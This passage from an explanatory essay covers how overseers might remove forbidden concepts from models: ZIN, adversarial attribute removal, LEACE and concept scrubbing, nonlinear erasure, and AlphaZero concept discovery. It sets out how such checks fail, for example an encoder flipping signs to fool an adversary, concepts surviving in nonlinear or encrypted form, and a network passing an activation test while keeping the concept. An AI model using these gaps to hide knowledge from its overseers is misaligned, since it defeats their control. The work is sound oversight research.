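Locatello and colleagues tried this in practice. They trained 12,600 models, using six methods at six strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random starting points each. The random start and the chosen strength seemed to matter more than the method. Some models separated the factors well, but there was apparently no way to identify them without the true labels, even when the researchers reused settings that had worked on other datasets. An overseer could therefore have a model that had isolated the forbidden factor and not know which model it was.

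The theorem does not apply when certain kinds of extra information are available. People can label the factors in some of the pictures or supply facts about how pictures relate to each other. For instance, an object in a video may move between frames while its shape and colour stay the same, which helps to separate position from the other factors. Designers may also know what effect a factor has without ever observing the factor directly. A stronger assumption about how the factors combine can also be enough. An older result shows that a program can recover independent factors if the data are a simple weighted sum of them and the factors do not follow a bell curve.

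### Digits with two equally good clues

Sometimes the data include the right answers to a task, and the overseer wants the model to ignore any feature that happens to correlate with them. The answers provide more information than pictures alone, but not enough.

A simple example is a set of pictures of the digits 0 and 1 in red or green, each labelled 0 or 1. The shape matches the label in 80 per cent of the pictures. If red stands for 0 and green for 1, the colour also matches the label in 80 per cent. Both match in 64 per cent, only the shape in 16, only the colour in 16, and neither in 4.

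These pictures might come from two batches of equal size, and there are at least two ways in which somebody could have made them:

| | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape determines the label: first batch | 80% | 90% |
| Shape determines the label: second batch | 80% | 70% |
| Colour determines the label: first batch | 90% | 80% |
| Colour determines the label: second batch | 70% | 80% |

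In the first account, people assigned the labels by shape, with some errors, and the colours followed the labels more closely in one batch than in the other. The model should ignore colour, because a third batch might have different colours. In the second account, colour and shape swap roles. If the two batches are mixed, both accounts give exactly the same collection of pictures and labels, so neither more pictures nor a more intelligent system would help to tell the accounts apart.

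In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, since its relation to the label then stays the same in different circumstances, or environments. They call other features that correlate with the label spurious. Whenever a spurious feature is related to the label in the mixed data, a different process could have produced the same data, and in that process at least part of the feature would be invariant. This holds even if one clue predicts the label better than the other. In their example, shape matched the label in 75 per cent of cases and colour in 85 per cent.

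They trained models on both versions of that example, then tested them on pictures in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would get 50 per cent right.

| Training | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Ordinary | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Weak model's failures | 21.2 | 74.2 |
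| Guessed environments | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Known environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Ordinary training and the weak-model method mostly relied on colour in both versions, so they did well only when colour was the right feature to use. The method that inferred the environments started from an ordinary model and depended on that model having learned the spurious feature, which held only in the first version. Only the method given each picture's environment did well in both.

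Lin and colleagues concluded that earlier methods without such information had worked because their assumptions suited the data they were tested on. The same applies to the product of experts, because its weak model may have learned a superficial cue or part of the real task, and the mixed data do not show which.

### Extra information about where the data came from

In the example with 80 per cent matches, the batch number is enough to get around the theorem. Someone who separates the pictures by batch will find that one feature matches the label equally often in both batches and the other does not, even if they have never thought about colour.

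Lin and colleagues developed a method for data that nobody has divided into environments but that comes with additional information, Z, such as the date or place of each observation. The method searches for a division of the data by Z that makes the relations between features and labels as unstable as possible. At the same time, it trains a model to use only features whose relations to the labels remain stable under that division.

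Z must meet two conditions. Once the invariant features are known, Z must provide no further information about the label. And for every spurious feature, some division by Z must change that feature's relation to the label. In terms of entropy, H, which measures uncertainty, the conditions are

H(Y | V, Z) = H(Y | V) and H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, Z) > 0,

where Y is the label, V the invariant features, S any spurious feature, and Z a division into environments based on the additional information. If shape determines the label in the 80 per cent example, the batch number meets both. Someone who knows the shape has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label with or without the batch number. Someone who knows the colour has 0.72 bits without it and about 0.68 bits with it. This small difference identifies colour as the feature to ignore.

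Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues proved that their method finds the invariant features if both conditions hold and fails if either does not. Their guarantees cover choosing among given features and linear combinations of them, but not the complicated features that deep networks learn.

An overseer cannot obtain Z by processing the same pictures and labels more cleverly. If the division depends on the labels, for example, Z reveals the label and breaks the first condition. Somebody has to know enough about where the data came from to judge that the date or place affects the label only through the invariant features, if at all. In one experiment, researchers trained models to classify land using satellite data from other continents, then tested them on Africa. The models were right 66.1 per cent of the time with location as Z, 62.5 per cent with climate as Z, and 58.3 per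 cent with ordinary training. Lin and colleagues say climate did worse than location because climate itself gives some information about the type of land.

Another test, which resembles the problem of a missing protected attribute, was to tell from a photograph whether a person was smiling. The researchers chose training data in which smiling was linked to gender, withheld the gender labels and used up to seven other labels as Z, including age, glasses and blond hair. On the test group where each model did worst, ordinary training scored 47.6 per cent, as did the new method with one of the other labels. The new method scored 63.5 per cent with four labels and 67.3 per cent with all seven. A method that had the gender labels scored 75.0 per cent.

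Some of the seven labels, such as blond hair, are probably proxies for gender. The correlations that make it hard to keep an attribute from a model can therefore also help an overseer who has no labels for that attribute to reduce its influence. However, the high cheekbones label may depend partly on the answer, because people's cheeks rise when they smile, and this would break the first condition.

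The bank would gain much less from this method. Its staff based their decisions directly on ethnicity, which makes ethnicity an invariant feature by Lin and colleagues' definition and the district a spurious one. A model that followed the definition perfectly would keep ethnicity, or the best available clues to it, and ignore the district. If the staff had been equally biased every year and at every branch, dividing the records by year or branch would not expose the bias either. To forbid a feature that determined past decisions, someone has to identify it and explain why the model should not use it.

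## Deleting a concept from a network's internal activations

An overseer who can label examples of a forbidden concept can try to remove it directly from a trained network. If part of the network's activations encodes the concept, the overseer could delete that part and leave the rest.

The commenter who explained in 2021 why it is hard to make a mind not think about something also proposed three experiments on the problem. They involve image-recognition networks that should not be able to tell two categories apart, such as cats and dogs.

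- Train a network to recognise images while a second network learns to tell cats from dogs by reading the first one's activations. Keep adjusting the first network so that the second does worse. Can the first network stay excellent on all other images while it sorts cats and dogs at random?
- Train an ordinary cat-and-dog classifier, then train another network whose activations cannot be used to predict the classifier's activations. The commenter expected this network to tell cats from dogs anyway.
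- Train a network that recognises everything but cannot tell cats from dogs, then lift the restriction and count how much further training it needs to learn the difference. If the distinction is closely entangled with the rest of what the network knows, it should need little.

Researchers have published experiments much like the ones on hiding a distinction from a second network and on relearning it. The experiment on another classifier's activations seems to have no published counterpart, though a small calculation gives part of the answer.

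### Training against an adversary

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) had already tried to hide a distinction from a second network, using Twitter messages instead of images. An encoder turned each message into a list of numbers. One small network used the list for a permitted task, such as deciding whether the message was positive or negative. Another, the adversary, used it to predict the author's race, gender or age group. Training reversed the sign of the adversary's error signal before passing it back to the encoder, so the adversary got better at reading the attribute while the encoder made it harder to read.

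The researchers balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. In every setting the adversary's accuracy ended close to 50 per cent, which looks like complete success. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the same lists. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and was trained on the same messages. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

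| Permitted task | Hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Permitted task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4, 64.7 |
| Whether the message mentions a user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2, 81.5 |
| Whether the message mentions a user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5, 75.6 |
| Whether the message mentions a user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7, 72.5 |

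Adversarial training therefore removed some of the information, but for gender and age it removed very little.

An adversary can score 50 per cent even when the attribute is fully recoverable. Suppose the encoder puts race into a single number, positive for one group and negative for the other, and the adversary learns to read the sign. The encoder can defeat it by swapping the signs, and can swap them back when the adversary catches up. The adversary averages about 50 per cent over time, yet at any moment the sign identifies the group perfectly, and an attacker who trains on a frozen encoder will learn to read it. A score far below 50 per cent is no safer, because if an adversary is wrong 70 per cent of the time, anyone can reverse its answers and be right 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter who pushes the adversary's accuracy down, as the 2021 proposal suggests, therefore has to stop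 at 50 per cent.

Elazar and Goldberg's encoders may not have done anything like this. But the researchers found that the messages for which attackers consistently identified the author's race tended to contain rarer words. They suspected that these words appear too rarely in training for the encoder to unlearn their association with one group. If so, the surviving forms of a forbidden concept will tend to be the unusual ones, which an overseer is also least likely to check.

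The researchers tried larger adversaries, stronger error signals and several adversaries at once, but no method removed the attribute completely. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's score for race in the sentiment task from 56.0 to 54.8 per cent, but with ten, the encoder could not learn the permitted task. They advised never trusting the adversary's own score and always training a separate attacker afterwards.

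Elazar and Goldberg's experiment differs from the 2021 proposal in two ways. Their encoder never had to recognise race, whereas cats and dogs would be among an image network's ordinary categories. They also tried to remove race from only the encoder's final list of numbers. Their results don't show how good an image network can be at everything else while it confuses two of its own categories.

### When linear predictors fail

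An attacker's failure is also weak evidence, because a better attacker might succeed. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) avoids this problem for a limited family of attackers by proving exactly when all of them fail.

The family consists of linear predictors, which score each class by a weighted sum of the activations. The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex, as the usual training losses are, meaning that the loss on an average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Under these conditions, no linear predictor can beat one that ignores the activations if and only if each activation has the same average in every class.

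One direction of the proof shows that if all the class averages coincide, no linear predictor can beat a constant one. Replacing each example's activations with its class average leaves each class's average score unchanged, because the predictor is linear, and cannot raise the average loss, because the loss is convex. Every example then has the same activations and gets the same scores, so a constant predictor would have done at least as well. Conversely, if the class averages differ, a linear predictor can reduce the standard classification loss below that of any constant by using the difference to adjust its scores.

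LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages coincide while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the rescaling. With two classes there is only one direction to delete, and the whole procedure reduces to

r(x) = x − s(x)d, with s(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

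Here x is the list of activations for one example, μ is the overall average, d is the difference between the two class averages, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances. Each example moves along the direction of d by an amount s(x) that depends on all its activations.

Suppose one activation equals z + n and another equals n, where z is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and n is 1 or −1 independently of the class. Only the first activation carries information about the class by itself. A crude eraser would set it to zero, which also destroys its copy of n. LEACE uses the second activation to calculate z and subtracts z from the first, which leaves n in both places. The average squared change is 1 with LEACE and 2 with the crude eraser.

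Belrose and colleagues tested their method, LEACE, on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They removed gender from the representation that the language model BERT computes for each text. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. An earlier method, INLP, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions it uses. In a test with 18 parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, LEACE deleted 17 directions, while INLP deleted 360 and still left some of the part-of-speech information.

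### What the labels have to get right

LEACE requires a label for every example it learns from, so somebody or something must already recognise the concept, though nobody needs to know how the network represents it.

It also tolerates one kind of label noise remarkably well. Suppose the labels for a two-class concept are wrong at random, in a share e₀ of one class and e₁ of the other. The covariance between the activations and the noisy labels is then

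(1 − e₀ − e₁) × (the covariance with the true labels).

Random labelling errors shrink the covariance between activations and labels but do not change its direction, and LEACE uses only the direction. With enough data, a labeller who is wrong 30 per cent of the time in both classes would therefore lead to the same deletion as a perfect one. Such errors do much more damage to a data filter.

Systematic labeling errors can cause LEACE to miss part of a concept. If the overseer never labels one kind of example in the forbidden class, and the network represents that kind along a different direction, nothing in the labels would lead LEACE to delete that direction. An overseer who knows the concept only roughly is more likely to make this sort of error than random ones.

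### What equal averages leave behind

Even with perfect labels, LEACE can leave a concept that a nonlinear predictor can recover. Suppose there are two activations and four equally common inputs. The inputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class, and those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) belong to the other. Both classes have the average (0, 0), so the theorem applies and every linear predictor fails. The activations also have no covariance with the label, so LEACE leaves them unchanged. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so a predictor that multiplies them can identify the class every time.

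A network could easily use this. The absolute value of the sum of the coordinates is 2 for the first class and 0 for the second, and one ordinary layer with two hidden units can compute it.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the theorem in *LEACE* concerns convex losses, and that even a linear score can still rank members of one class above members of the other when the class averages are equal. Suppose the activation is always 0 in one class, while in the other it is 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, so a linear predictor trained with a convex loss can do no better than a constant. But a threshold of 0.5 would correctly classify all of the first class and nine-tenths of the second. The claim in the *LEACE* abstract that no linear classifier can detect the concept is therefore broader than what the theorem proves.

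The same paper distinguishes equal averages overall from equal averages within each category of the permitted task. For each profession in the biographies, Belrose and colleagues compared how often a classifier correctly identified the profession of women and of men. The typical difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the edit, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the edited representations, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement. LEACE had equalized the averages for men and women across all the biographies, but not necessarily among nurses or among surgeons.

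The refitting is also a small version of the relearning experiment. In the earlier biology tests, a model trained to corrupt its activations on forbidden text relearned the subject much faster than the filtered models did. That fits the commenter's guess that a network quickly relearns a distinction if it has kept everything related to it, but none of these tests used a network that could recognise everything except the difference between two categories.

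### Scrubbing every layer

A concept that survives an edit in one layer may still be detectable in a later one. If a layer computes the product from the four-point example and passes it on as a separate activation, a linear eraser in the next layer can delete it. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to the input of every layer in turn and fits each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed.

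They scrubbed parts of speech from Meta's LLaMA models and from Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. The program spaCy labeled about 4.2 million tokens by part of speech. The table shows the models' text-prediction error in bits per byte.

| Model | No change | Random directions deleted | Parts of speech deleted | Guessing from token frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
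| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Deleting the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the models depended on the ones that LEACE removed. But the result is discouraging as a demonstration of banning a concept. Grammar is involved in nearly every prediction a language model makes, and the scrubbed Pythia 12B did worse than a program that ignores context. Losing only grammatical information should not push a model below that level, so the edits probably also gave later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on.

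Belrose and colleagues wanted tests on much narrower concepts that also checked how the models behave. They also suggested scrubbing a network during training, so that it might never rely on the concept, but did not know whether training would "circumvent" the constraint by storing the concept in a nonlinear form. The four-point example shows that such forms exist. Whether training produces them probably depends on how much the concept would help with the permitted tasks.

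### Nonlinear erasure

The next step is to prevent nonlinear predictors from recovering the concept as well. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tries to do this by learning a projection that makes the classes' distributions match, not just their averages, but calls the general task "largely an open problem".

One family of methods extends the list of activations with new numbers computed from them. Giving each of the four points a third coordinate, the product of the first two, makes the class averages (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), so a linear method can find the difference. Nobody knows in advance which combinations will matter, so the methods add many. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method of this kind. According to *MANCE* (2026), Obliviator uses random waves computed from the activations as the extra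 numbers, then repeatedly removes the directions among them that best predict the concept.

Belrose and colleagues report that earlier erasers that used one family of combinations as the extra numbers did not work well against predictors that used another family.

Some damage to permitted tasks is unavoidable whatever the method. In the four-point example, suppose that one permitted task needs the first coordinate and another needs the second. Anyone who can recover both coordinates can multiply them to get the class, so no edit can hide the class without sacrificing at least one of the tasks. The class is entangled with the two tasks together, even though neither coordinate reveals anything about it alone.

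Akbari and colleagues measured this tradeoff by erasing an attribute gradually and recording how much useful information remained at each stage. They report a better tradeoff than earlier methods achieved. Erasure also removed less useful information from the representations of more capable models, which had separated the attribute from other information more cleanly. This is encouraging because people most want to restrict capable models.

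An edit can also fail by producing activations unlike any the network would compute. *MANCE* adds a step to existing erasers to keep the edited activations close to those that arise naturally, and reports less damage to other information in a wide range of settings.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) aims for a guarantee against all predictors. One network turns the activations into a new list of numbers that should be statistically independent of the concept, and another reconstructs the original activations from that list and the concept's label. If the list is independent of the concept, no predictor can recover the concept from it, and a good reconstruction shows that little else was lost. But independence is hard to verify, because a test on a finite sample can miss a complicated relationship for the same reason that an attacker can.

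Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without damaging other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations might contain the concept in encrypted form, and both an eraser and the predictor in the veto proposal would fail. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce strong encryption, but this possibility makes a proof of complete erasure for arbitrary activations unlikely.

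### Hiding another classifier's activations

The four points also apply to the proposal to make one network's activations useless for predicting another's. The proposal was meant to use an existing classifier to pick out the forbidden distinction, so that nobody would have to describe it.

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier has two activations just before its output, x and y, each of them 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. It answers "cat" when they are equal. Another network has a single activation, a = xy, which is 1 exactly when the classifier answers "cat", so this network has the whole concept. But whatever the value of a, x is as likely to be 1 as −1, and so is y. No predictor, linear or otherwise, can therefore do better than chance at guessing x or y from a, and the network passes the test perfectly.

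The commenter was therefore right that the test can fail in this way. Experiments would have to show whether a trained network would end up in such a state. LEACE could enforce a linear version of the ban, since it also works when the label is a list of continuous numbers. But for a classifier with 500 activations, it might have to delete 500 directions, most of which have little connection to cats or dogs.

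### Directions that nobody has labelled

Without labels or a classifier, an overseer can still find directions in a network's activations. Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of them. To delete a direction v of length 1 from an activation vector x, the overseer replaces x with x − (v · x)v. This calculation is easy and doesn't require knowing what v represents.

However, a person or another model still has to decide what each direction means before choosing v, as Claude did for the medical features in the filtering experiments. No statistic of the activations can replace this judgement, because directions for dangerous and harmless concepts may be equally strong, sparse and useful to the network. An overseer who lacks a concept may dismiss its direction as noise or mislabel it as a similar concept they know.

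Been Kim (2023), a researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrated this gap in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* with two overlapping circles, H for the concepts humans have and M for those a machine has. People can discuss what is in the overlap. The part of M outside H contains what only the machine knows, and Kim expected it to produce behaviour that people are not prepared for.

Her example of a concept that is hard to pass on was the Korean word *jeong*, which means something between liking and love that is never romantic and has to grow slowly. She said a foreigner would have to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it properly. People in different cultures at least have families and want to survive, and she thought the gap between people and machines might be much larger.

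Kim also gave an example of researchers assuming that the circles coincide. For years they had used methods that colour the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2018 she and her colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that the coloured pictures looked almost the same. People had been reading sensible explanations into a method whose output hardly depended on what the network had learned. An overseer who names directions by looking at examples could make a similar mistake, and would need a test that can show when a name is wrong.

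### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

If the machine has a concept and the overseer does not, the overseer might learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans don't.

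They had no labels for such concepts, so they used AlphaZero's own preferences. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and settles on the one it rates highest. If it prefers one continuation because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present there than in the continuations it rejected. The researchers looked for a direction v that

minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

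where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the preferred and the rejected continuation. Minimising the sum makes most entries of v zero, which keeps the concept simple. (The inequality needs some margin in practice, because a v made up entirely of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.) If AlphaZero was avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They left out pairs of continuations that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between those might have been arbitrary.

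This produced many candidate directions, which the researchers tested in two ways. One test was whether another chess network could learn from them. For each direction, they picked positions from AlphaZero's games that strongly expressed it, trained the network to copy AlphaZero's moves there, and tested it on new positions of the same kind. A direction with no useful content would not have helped the network in the new positions. According to Kim, this test eliminated 96 per cent of the candidates.

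The researchers also tested whether the concept was new to people. They fed AlphaZero positions from grandmasters' games and from its own, and recorded which directions its activations used for each. In two of the later layers, the activations for its own games used more independent directions than those for the human games. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the directions for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. Someone who doesn't understand the concept can still run this test, as long as there is a good record of what people already know, which chess has in its archive of grandmaster games.

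Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the last stage. They first chose moves in a set of positions. Next they saw what AlphaZero would have played, with no explanation, and finally they chose moves in new positions that called for the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often after seeing its moves than before, and Kim said some of them had improved significantly. She also said there were concepts none of them learned.

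In one position, most players would continue a natural attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan was slow and gave the opponent time to respond, but it was the only one that kept the advantage. In another example Kim described, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two less valuable pieces to gain lasting control of the board rather than an immediate win. The grandmasters called such ideas clever, but also unnatural and hard to spot.

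Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and a proof of concept. With four players, one person's good day can change the overall result. Comparing scores before and after the lesson also cannot separate its effect from that of extra practice with this kind of puzzle, or from a difference in difficulty between the two sets of positions. The players were ideal pupils, too. The researchers chose them partly because concepts just beyond human knowledge might be within their reach, and such people would be much harder to find in a field without rankings.

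### Whether a pupil could enforce a ban

Schut and colleagues tested whether grandmasters could learn to play more like AlphaZero, but not whether they could recognise a concept wherever it occurs, as an overseer would need to. They found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and roughly described the one behind the queen's retreat as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board. A rule against such manoeuvres would forbid a great deal of ordinary chess.

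Go players' experience suggests that skill can grow for years without producing a better definition of the concepts involved. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, an article by the journalist Michelle Kim, a leading player says that learning from AI involves developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move. Another person quoted there says that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves. An overseer could still use a gut feeling to label examples for LEACE or a classifier, but other people would find those labels hard to check, and any blind spot in the feeling would cause systematic errors.

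Chess also has a measure of success, and AlphaZero's preferred sequences of moves were worth studying because they won games. An overseer will often lack such a measure. To find an unknown concept of manipulation in the same way, researchers would need a system that tries different ways of influencing people and a score for how well each one works. Building these would come close to building the manipulative system they want to prevent.

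If the overseer learns the concept from the system, the system already has it. The overseer could then delete the concept from this system or filter the next system's training data, but it would be too late to prevent the concept from first appearing. And if the overseer was supposed to stay ignorant, for secrecy or for protection from manipulation, learning the concept would defeat that purpose.

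The test for novelty suggests a way to avoid the lesson. An overseer could keep only the directions that AlphaZero uses on human games and delete all the others. With this allow-list for activations, nobody would have to name what was removed. Schut and colleagues used the test only to choose concepts for teaching. Their findings also suggest a weakness in such a list. Many of the concepts they discovered combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual human principles, and the list would not block a new combination of permitted directions.
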